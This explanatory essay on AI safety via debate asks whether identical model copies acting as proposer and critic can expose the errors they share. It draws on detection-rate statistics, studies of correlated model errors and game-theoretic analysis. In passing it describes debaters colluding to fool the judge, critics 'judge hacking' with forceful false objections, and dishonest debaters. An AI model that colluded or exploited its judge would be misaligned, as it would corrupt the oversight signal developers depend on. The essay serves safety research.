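# Whether debate between identical copies of a model exposes the errors they share

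## Debate training, self-play and shared errors

Debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems in which two AI debaters argue before a judge, whose verdict rewards one at the other's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then working at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* to address a weakness in human supervision. Developers often train a model by rewarding the outputs that people approve of, which works only while people can tell a good output from a bad one. A long proof or a large program may contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice, and then training rewards work that merely looks right. In debate, a second AI system, as capable as the first, searches for the flaw, and the judge has the easier job of deciding who has the better argument.

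In practice, the two debaters are usually copies of the same model, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves). If the model makes a mistake because it learned something incorrectly, its copy may not point the mistake out, even when it is rewarded for objecting.

### The 2018 game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, a human in the original proposal, reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, with an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater benefits from letting the other's bad argument pass.

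Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement raises a fact that the judge had not considered, and the debate ends when one side expects that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. The judge therefore follows a single line of argument instead of weighing everything relevant to the choice. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that is true in a given setting has to be tested, though Irving and colleagues support it with results from complexity theory about debaters who play perfectly.

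The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model plays against itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. Each side receives a reward after a debate, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the model's weights to make winning statements more likely. As the model improves, it faces a stronger opponent. Both sides also share weights for safety, because a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent could not refute. Shared weights keep the two roughly equal. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, warned that self-play might reach neither optimal play nor correct statements.

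According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, language models were too weak in 2018 to test debate in words, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. The experimenters had decided in advance which debater was honest, so the experiment could not test what happens when both debaters make the same mistake.

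### A training method first

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train a model. The debate supplies the reward, and the developer wants a model whose first answer is good, so that after training it can answer without a debate. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Research update* because so many readers miss it. Many people picture debate as a way to answer one question by running the debate and reading the verdict. Debate can also be used that way, and most published experiments have asked whether it helps a judge reach better verdicts, according to Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*.

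When a debate fails to expose an error and the judge accepts the wrong answer, the reward makes answers of that kind more likely on later questions.

Recent training runs mostly use a simpler game than the original, in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic assesses or attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models this way on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The proposer is told that an opponent will look for any error. By default, the critic is told to give the one error that changes the outcome, or to confirm the solution if it is right. Both roles begin with reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times. The proposer's reward is *r*, the share of votes it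 receives, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. About half of each training batch comes from the model's turns as proposer and half from its turns as critic, and both halves update the same weights.

### One exchange, with a mistake in it

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their work at OpenAI in late 2019, includes a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but in its example a dishonest debater claims nine. Suppose instead that the proposer honestly mistakes 9 for a prime. It answers "nine" and explains that five of the primes are at most 10 and four are greater than 10.

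The critic checks the lower half and objects that only 2, 3, 5 and 7 are prime there, because 9 is three times three. The judge can settle the dispute by checking that one multiplication, without counting the primes up to 20. If seven of the judge's eight votes go against the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.125 and the critic's is 0.875. The update then makes the model a little less likely to count 9 as prime when it proposes, and a little more likely to try factoring a doubtful number when it criticises.

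Now suppose the model has wrongly learned that 9 is prime. The critic also counts five primes up to 10 and reports no error. The judge is weaker than either debater and has no objection to consider, so it votes for the proposer, and the reward reinforces the wrong answer. A current model is unlikely to make this mistake, but a misremembered theorem or a faulty rule of thumb common in the training data could have the same result.

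### What two copies have in common

Two debaters with the same weights have the same knowledge and the same habits of reasoning, including the bad ones. Barnes and colleagues use this similarity to pin down evasive arguments. An honest debater can do this by predicting how its opponent would answer a question, because copies "know everything the other knows".

The copies still differ in several ways. Their prompts give them different instructions, and their roles give them different tasks, since the critic starts with a finished solution while the proposer has to write one. Their outputs can also differ by chance, even on the same prompt, because a model draws each word from a range of likely ones. And each copy has read different text, including its own private reasoning. The 2018 proposal discussed reducing this last difference by giving each debater the other's activations, the internal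 values that a network computes as it works. This would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, but it would help less with a mistake that neither copy recognizes.

Whether a copy accepts or rejects an error can depend heavily on what it has just read or written. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes self-play training on school-level mathematics problems in which a model's own verdicts served as the reward. In a set-up that kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from about 72% to 94%. Yet the same model rejected almost all of the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first, even with the other answer still in view. The experiment tested a judge, however, so it does not directly show how a critic would behave when its reward depends on winning.

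### Shared errors, slips and collusion

A shared error is a wrong answer or step that the model produces in one role and usually fails to refute in the other. Errors are shared to different degrees, which can be measured by the detection rate, the probability that one sampled critique by a copy correctly identifies the flaw in a given wrong answer. If the detection rate for an error is 5%, a single critique will very likely miss it, but the chance that at least one of twenty independent critiques catches it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the rate is zero, no number of critiques will help.

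If a model makes an accidental slip, such as dropping a minus sign, a second run would seldom repeat it, and another copy of the model reading the solution will probably notice it.

Collusion also differs from a shared error in that the critic could make the objection but withholds it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Systems that were already misaligned might instead cooperate to fool the judge, so the researchers start from models that they think are not misaligned enough to do so. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* also treats the zero-sum reward as essential and warns that well-meant changes to it could break the method. A shared error needs no cooperation and can survive a perfectly zero-sum reward,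 because a critic that is trying to win still has no correct objection to make.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes an intermediate case in which both debaters know that the conclusion of a long argument is false, but neither can tell which step is wrong. The critic's disbelief does little to help the judge, who sees one debater vouch for the argument and the other doubt it without identifying a flaw. By the definition above, the faulty step is a shared error, even though only the judge believes the conclusion.

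### Two views of what a copy can do

On one view, opposing rewards make each copy look for the other's mistakes. A model may fail to write a correct solution but still be able to find the flaw in one. The proposer who counted nine primes had no particular reason to recheck the list, whereas the critic is rewarded only for finding a mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, whose job is to look for flaws as aggressively as possible. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts debate, in which a critic can bring out evidence against the answer, with a setup in which the judge hears only the proposer.

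A copy has the same knowledge as the proposer, so it is well placed to find the weak points in the proposer's argument. A participant in the forum thread on the 2018 proposal, *AI Safety via Debate*, argued that a strategic debater could steer the exchange towards an error deep in an argument that other training methods might never reach. A correct critique that appears only once in twenty attempts wins when it appears, so training makes it more common. The proposer then starts losing with the wrong answer and stops giving it. If this is right, self-play gradually removes shared errors.

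Defenders of debate can also set it a narrower goal. Barnes and Christiano want to learn anything that a model knows, and they are concerned with harm from misalignment more than from incompetence. If no copy could recognise a mistake under any prompt, the model does not know about it, and missing it would reflect a limit on the model's ability that debate was never meant to remove.

The opposing view holds that a copy cannot point out a mistake that it would make itself, because its critique comes from the same weights. Reward changes which outputs are common, but it adds no fact that the model lacks, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model at least occasionally produces. If the detection rate is close to zero, the correct critique never appears during training and so is never rewarded. Because the critic is still rewarded for winning, training will strengthen whatever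 else sways the judge, such as a forceful objection to a correct step. This is judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses instead of by being right.

On this view, a debate can leave the judge worse off. Barnes and colleagues told judges that they could take a claim as true if both debaters agreed on it. This advice is sensible if at least one debater is honest and well informed, as they asked judges to assume. But two copies may agree because they make the same mistake, and the judge then becomes more confident in it. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving worried that ties might act as an attractor, so that both debaters would want to give the same answer even when it was slightly wrong. The judge may also fail to see the mistake. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the work of Elasky and colleagues, suggested that a critic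 from the judge's own model family might miss the same errors the judge misses.

Some of the writing behind this second view concerns consensus discussion, which much research confusingly calls "multi-agent debate". In it, copies compare answers and revise or vote, with no reward for winning. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) models each participant's next answer as the product of its prior leanings and a factor for every answer it has just read. When those answers come from similar sources, the factors all favor the same answer and the group entrenches its misconception. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) identifies the same two causes, a biased starting point and the influence of peers. Only the biased starting point applies directly to debate with opposing rewards, where a critic gains nothing by agreeing.

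### Four steps from error to exposure

The disagreement is easier to test once the process is in pieces. For debate to expose a shared error, four things have to happen:

1. A copy argues against the error. This is not automatic. Wells and colleagues found that two debaters who were free to choose often proposed essentially the same solution, then agreed or bickered over superficial details. A fixed critic role makes disagreement more likely, as do assigned sides, a rule that tells each debater which answer to defend, whatever it believes.
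2. The copy finds the flaw. Attacking an answer is easy; the critique has to identify what is actually wrong with it.
3. Training makes the copy find the flaw more often. Correct critiques must turn up often enough to earn reward, and must earn more than false ones.
4. The copy convinces the judge, who may be unable to follow a correct critique or may make the same mistake as the debaters.

Within a single debate, the chance of exposure is the product of three probabilities: that the critic attacks the answer, that an attack identifies the flaw, and that the judge accepts a critique that identifies it. With made-up values of 90%, 20% and 70%, the result is about 13%. The product of the first two is the detection rate, here 18%, which training has to raise. But training rewards the critic based on the judge's verdict, so if the judge keeps rejecting a correct critique, training makes that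 critique rarer.

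## How often two copies make the same mistake

A copy may catch some of a model's wrong answers almost every time and others rarely or never, so each wrong answer has its own detection rate, *d*. If a developer independently samples *m* critiques of one wrong answer, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is (1 − *d*)ᵐ.

Take 100 wrong answers whose detection rates average 0.5. One critique of each answer will miss about 50 flaws, however the rates vary around that average. Further critiques give very different results:

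| Detection rates of the 100 answers | Missed after 1 critique each | After 5 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| Half 1, half 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 50 | 39 | 4 |

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each has a fixed chance of being found in any one round of critique. If every chance is 0.5, each round halves the number of undetected flaws, and five rounds leave about 3. If half of the chances are 1 and half are 0, the first round finds 50 flaws and later rounds find no more. If half are 0.95 and half are 0.05, five rounds still miss about 39 flaws, but fifty rounds miss only about 4.

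An experiment with one critique per answer would measure 50% in all three cases. The developer could not tell from that result whether the missed flaws are hard to find or impossible to find. The difference matters because training can help only with flaws that a copy sometimes finds.

### Rare finds and impossible ones

A small detection rate is hard to distinguish from zero. If fifty critiques all miss a flaw, the detection rate may be zero, but a rate of 5% would also produce fifty misses about 8% of the time. A rate of one in a million is effectively zero for a training run that samples only a few thousand critiques. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), an analysis of repeated security checks, similarly distinguishes a zero rate, which limits what repetition can achieve, from a tiny positive rate, where the limit is budget or deadlines.

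Bay and Yearick (2026) prove general versions of these results in *When More Sampling Hurts*, for a model that attempts a set of problems many times. Their proofs also apply to critiques if a correct critique replaces a correct answer. As the number of attempts grows, the share of flaws found approaches the share whose rate is above zero. For any fixed number of attempts above one, a calculation from the average rate overstates the share found unless all the rates are equal. The chance of missing a flaw in all *m* attempts, (1 − *d*)ᵐ, is convex in *d*, so flaws with below-average rates add more misses than flaws with above-average rates remove.

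Bay and Yearick also show that if the detection rates extend smoothly down towards zero, the number of misses falls only as a power of the number of critiques, *m*, much more slowly than the exponential fall for a single flaw. If the 100 detection rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the expected number of misses is 100/(*m* + 1), which is about 17 after five critiques and 2 after fifty. To halve the remaining misses, the developer must roughly double the number of critiques.

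In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in repeated attempts by Pythia, a family of small open models, at 128 competition mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over all the problems shrank as a power law. After many attempts, a small group of problems with tiny success rates accounted for most of the remaining failures.

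The formula also assumes that critiques of the same flaw are independent once *d* is known. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption for answers. They took cases in which a model's most common answer was wrong and used other runs to estimate how likely the model was to give each wrong answer. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, it reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, but only 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Differences between runs could account for the rest, since many people had collected the GPT-4.1 data using their own prompts.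 One rate per flaw therefore seems a reasonable simplification while the prompt stays the same, although critiques may behave differently from answers.

### How detection rates vary in practice

Repeated searches for software bugs give some idea of how widely detection rates vary. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by a security company, language models scanned the same code five times. They found 158 of the flaws on the company's reference list, 134 of them in all five scans. A flaw with a detection rate of 0.5 would be found in all five scans only once in 32 times, so most of these rates must be close to 1. The models also reported problems that were not on the list, some of which may be false alarms. About half of these unlisted problems appeared in only one scan.

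*PROBE* (2026) similarly describes the findings of repeated bug searches as a stable core of likely ones and an unlimited pool of rare ones. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library. On average, three scans recovered 76% of everything the ten found, and five recovered 86%. Repeated scans caught flaws that the model had overlooked in a particular scan, but they did not make up for knowledge that the detection system lacked.

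None of these totals includes a flaw that every scan missed, so they cannot show how many flaws have a detection rate of zero. A model may also be worse at catching its own mistakes than bugs in other people's code. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can catch random errors very well and still miss many of the errors that its own generator tends to make.

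The detection rate depends on the prompt as well as the weights. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for flaws that the experimenters had planted in chains of reasoning. When the flaw was a missing premise, the models noticed it 31% of the time with a generic prompt and 79% of the time with a prompt based on a list of error types. With either prompt, the models wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. A third prompt, which asked specifically about omissions, raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%. A low detection rate with one prompt therefore does not show that the model is unable to detect the flaw.

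### Errors that one model repeats

The detection rate is probably near zero for mistakes that a model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more. When the most likely answer was wrong, they classed the error as self-consistent if the other 15 all meant the same thing, and as inconsistent if any differed. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

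Tan and colleagues then tested ways of detecting both types of error. One method asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as a score. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two sets of questions, this method's AUROC was 0.67–0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent ones. The models were therefore worse at recognising the errors they always made, but in most cases they did better than guessing. A method that looks for disagreement between samples did about as well as guessing on self-consistent errors, or worse, as expected when the samples all agree.

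Sixteen matching answers is a strict requirement. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures the probability that two wrong answers by the same model to the same question are identical, which is closer to the situation of two copies. If a model gives *n* wrong answers and *k* of them are identical, that answer contributes *k*(*k* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), and the probability is the sum of the contributions from all the different wrong answers. For example, if four of six wrong answers are identical and the other two match no other answer, the probability is 12/30, or 0.4.

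Althoubi drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks from two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can use the same weights to answer with or without written reasoning. Without reasoning, two wrong answers to the same question matched with a probability between 0.10 and 0.65, depending on the benchmark and model size. With reasoning, the range was 0.19 to 0.77, and the probability rose in all ten comparisons. Question format explains some of the variation between benchmarks. Two random wrong answers to a four-option question match a third of the time, but they would rarely match on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

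A model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and the ones it still gets wrong may be those with one especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The probability that two wrong answers matched still rose with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data. Reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A debate between copies that reason would therefore have fewer errors to expose, but the copies would be more likely to share those errors.

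Even when a model gives the same answer across many samples, that answer can be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed coursework in which 53 participants each sampled OpenAI models 50 times per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer to a GPQA question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, even though participants wrote their own prompts. In a smaller check with ten samples per question, 36% of the high-agreement answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were wrong.

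Some of these shared mistakes may not be real errors, since Ding found GPQA questions that seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions, so some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list rather than a false belief about science. A critic that has to argue about the content of an answer might not repeat that sort of mistake.

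### Errors that different models share

Different models also make many of the same mistakes, though accurate models will agree often just because both are right. To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA, or κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that an answer drawn from one model matches an answer drawn from the other. For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products, then average over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models would reach if they gave the right option the same average probability as the real models and divided the rest evenly among the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree as much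 as independent models would, and a positive κ means they agree more.

Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for the right option plus 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 for the wrong ones, or 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.76, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Two copies with the same prompt have identical probabilities, so their observed agreement is the chance that two samples from one model match. Their κ reaches 1 only if the model gives the same answer every time it is sampled on a question.

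Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two collections of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. In a separate test with nine models as judges, each judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after a correction for accuracy. This matters for debate because the judge may have the same blind spot as the debaters. However, these results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues left debate to future work.

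Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They took the questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They had two large sets of results:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
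| HELM leaderboard (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The comparison with random choice overstates how similar the models are, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But for a debate, it makes little difference whether two debaters choose the same wrong option because it is tempting or because they learned from the same text.

Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models agree on errors. In the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and a shared architecture added 7.6. In the HELM data, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. By their estimates, two HELM models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. The same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points in the Hugging Face data. Copies have the same developer, architecture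 and accuracy, so all three factors would make their errors more alike.

Tan and colleagues found less overlap, but they measured it differently. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure includes questions that Llama answered correctly, and the test used open-ended questions and required Llama to repeat the error in every sample. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and a model that errs on a HELM question has just three wrong options to choose from. Two models can therefore have quite different sets of self-consistent errors and still often choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

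### Individual error and shared error

Even if two models' errors are strongly correlated, few errors will escape both models if each makes few to begin with. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two influences. Suppose that two models judge the same list of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of them, the second accepts a share *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. The share of false claims that both accept is then

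*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. If both models have the same error rate *p*, the formula becomes *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With an error rate of 20%, both models accept 4% of the false claims if their errors are independent, about 10% if ρ is 0.36, and the full 20% if ρ is 1. Two copies that judge the same claim with the same prompt and no random sampling always give the same verdict, so ρ is 1 and the second copy catches none of the first copy's errors. In a debate, only the critic's different prompt, role and random draws can lower the correlation.

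Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. They mainly used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. On average, the two models in a pair both accepted the same 9.1% of false claims. Independent errors would have produced 5.4 points of this overlap, and correlation between the models' errors added the other 3.7. The less accurate model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes, so the rest would have passed without an objection.

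Pairs from the same model family had an average error correlation of 0.36, against 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, against 9.8% for same-family pairs), and with a second type of probe it was slightly higher (8.9%, against 8.4%). Mixing different models may therefore help less than the lower correlation suggests, especially if the second model is less accurate.

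Counting shared errors normally requires the right answers, which a developer may not have. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this need by giving both models each claim and its opposite. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and also "61 is larger than 72", they share an error, and the developer can see this without doing the arithmetic. The check fails when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then as consistent as if both were right.

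In these tests, both models judged fixed claims without any written reasoning. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written.

### Why agreement does not settle the matter

These studies all count how often models give or accept the same wrong answer. They do not show what a copy would do if it were told to attack that answer and rewarded for succeeding. Checking a finished answer may be easier than producing one (the generator–verifier gap), so fifteen identical wrong answers are compatible with any detection rate from 0 to 1.

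A copy that disagrees with a wrong answer has not necessarily found the error, since its own answer may also be wrong or it may be unable to name the faulty step. To measure the detection rate *d* directly, a researcher would collect wrong answers with known flaws, have the same model write many critiques of each, and count how many identify the flaw.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the type of check can matter. Six small models answered questions about medical images. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79% of cases. When it saw its wrong answer and judged whether it was correct, it accepted it 71% of the time. For all six models, the odds of accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was their own as when it was another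 model's.

Jin and colleagues then gave the same models a narrower task. If a fresh answer differed from the one the model had accepted, the model identified the smallest visible difference between the two, such as the side of the body on which something should appear. It then looked for that feature in the image without seeing either answer. This check overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. The same model could therefore detect some errors it had previously accepted. However, a critic with that record would miss most of the errors and raise enough false objections that the result would depend heavily on how well the judge could tell them from valid ones.

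## What theory says about opposing rewards and shared errors

The models in those tests gained nothing by finding a mistake, whereas in debate the critic wins by finding one. Much of the theoretical work tries to prove that this reward makes honesty the winning strategy. The proofs are sound for debaters that can always find the flaw in a false answer. Whether they apply to shared errors depends on whether a critic can find the flaw when it is prone to the same error.

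### Optimal play

A debate game is at equilibrium when neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every equilibrium, and would look for details that the other had missed. They also hoped that self-play would come close to an equilibrium.

The main support for opposing rewards is a theorem in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. With optimal play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Without debaters, the same judge could settle only problems that are quick to solve.

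For example, in a debate over how many primes there are up to a billion, Alice states the total and how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. A wrong total always loses because Bob has a correct reply in every round.

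However, Bob needs to know the true counts to pick the right half each time. If he has made the same mistake as Alice, he sees nothing to dispute. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that near-optimal debaters will play honestly, sometimes missing an argument but never misleading on purpose. A shared error is a missed argument of this kind, so it could survive even if debaters played this way.

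### What a copy knows about its opponent

Real debaters have limited computing power, but two copies at least have the same knowledge. Barnes and colleagues used this in a rule they call cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a particular statement. The saved copy does not know how the debate continued, so it cannot reinterpret the statement to suit a later argument. The questioner can ask about ten times and show the judge the most revealing answer.

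Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination because dishonest human debaters kept changing what they claimed to have meant, and it seemed to help. But cross-examination exposes inconsistency, and a sincere mistake can be consistent. If a model believes that 9 is prime, ten saved copies of it will all give the same wrong answer.

Copies with equal knowledge may also direct their effort differently. Suppose two copies each receive a different puzzle, and the first to solve its puzzle wins. Each will work only on its own puzzle and learn little about the other, although it could have solved either. Debaters with assigned sides might likewise concentrate on their own case and overlook weak points in the opposing one.

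One reply is for the debaters to share activations, as the 2018 proposal suggested, which makes them something like one network with a separate output for each side. Each debater receives the other's earlier activations as fixed inputs, so training can't shape Alice's reasoning to disrupt Bob's. A fixed critic role solves the problem of effort more simply, because the critic's only task is to examine the proposer's answer.

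### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. They wanted a game that an honest debater could win with little more computation than the problem itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also wanted people to check only a small part of the work.

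Suppose the task is a procedure with *T* steps, some of which need a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. The simplest version of the game has three moves:

1. The proposer carries out the procedure and writes down every step.
2. The critic names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries on which it depends. The proposer wins if the step is right, and the critic wins if it is wrong.

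If the proposer's claim is true, an honest proposer beats every possible critic, because its record contains no wrong step. Any record that supports a false claim must contain a wrong step, which an honest critic can find by carrying out the procedure itself, so the critic then beats every possible proposer. The honest side's computing time grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the procedure is.

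People can judge the same thing differently, so another version of the game uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer might leave out a study because it estimates that 75% of raters would see a clear flaw in the methods. If the critic challenges this step, people rate the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. An honest proposer wins this version at least three times in five when the claim is true, and an honest critic holds any proposer to at most two wins in five when it is false. The number of human judgements stays small only if slight changes in judgement at many steps cannot add up to a large change in the result.

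The theorems guarantee that an honest winning strategy exists and takes a feasible amount of computation, but not that training will find it or that a particular copy can carry it out. In the proofs, the honest critic can consult the same human judgements as the judge. A trained critic and proposer must both predict those judgements from the same weights. If both wrongly predict that people will accept a study's methods, the proposer includes the study and the critic does not challenge it.

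Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold if the debaters' predictions were only approximately correct. The question also matters after training, because they propose that a developer should then trust the proposer's output unless the critic objects.

Refereed delegation, an older method from cryptography developed by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, lets a client with little computing power get the right answer from several servers running the same program, on the explicit assumption that at least one server is honest. The client doesn't need to know which one. If the servers' answers differ, the client traces the disagreement to a single step and checks that step itself. If every server has the same fault, they all return the same wrong answer and the client accepts it. Debate between copies also needs one participant that is right, but it relies on training to produce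 one.

### When the truth pays

A small game shows how good the critic has to be. The proposer can give either the truth or a false answer that both copies find plausible. The critic can reply with a vague objection or with the real refutation. Suppose the proposer wins with these probabilities:

| Proposer's answer | Against a vague objection | Against the real refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.7 | 0.7 |
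| Shared false answer | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The judge is imperfect, so the truth wins only 70% of the time, whatever the critic does. If the critic produces the refutation with probability *q*, the false answer wins with probability

0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.8 − 0.6*q*

This is below 0.7 only when *q* is above 1/6, so telling the truth is the better strategy only if the critic finds the refutation more than one time in six.

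A critic that could produce the refutation at will would always use it against the false answer, because doing so raises the critic's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.8. The false answer would then win only 20% of the time, so the proposer would do better by giving the true answer. The proposer is truthful at every equilibrium of this version, as Irving and colleagues hoped.

If the critic can find the refutation at most 5% of the time, however hard it tries, the false answer wins 77% of the time and the proposer does best by giving it. This too is an equilibrium, because each copy is playing as well as it can. The model therefore learns the wrong answer even though the opposing rewards have worked as intended.

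The threshold also depends on the judge. If the judge accepted the truth 90% of the time, a debater would do better by arguing for it even against a critic that never found the refutation. If the judge shared the debaters' misconception and accepted the truth only 40% of the time, the critic would need to find the refutation at least two times in three for the truth to be the better choice.

A critic that has passed the threshold may later fall below it. Once the proposer always tells the truth, the critic wins 30% of the time with either reply, so its reward no longer depends on whether it can give the refutation. Other training could then erode that skill. If *q* fell to 0.1, the false answer would win 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the true one, and the proposer would again be rewarded more for giving the false answer.

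The signal weakens well before the proposer becomes fully truthful. Let *e* be the share of its answers that are false. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the average push towards the refutation is proportional to 0.6*eq*(1 − *q*). This push is one-fiftieth as strong when 1% of answers are false as when half are, and it is zero if the critic never produces the refutation (*q* = 0).

Irving and colleagues foresaw this kind of cycle, in which debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They suggested that playing against opponents saved from earlier in training can sometimes prevent it, but they knew of no theory that guarantees stable self-play. In the game above, refuting an error at least becomes valuable again when the error returns, so a critic that still occasionally produces the refutation can relearn it.

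### Flaws that neither copy can locate

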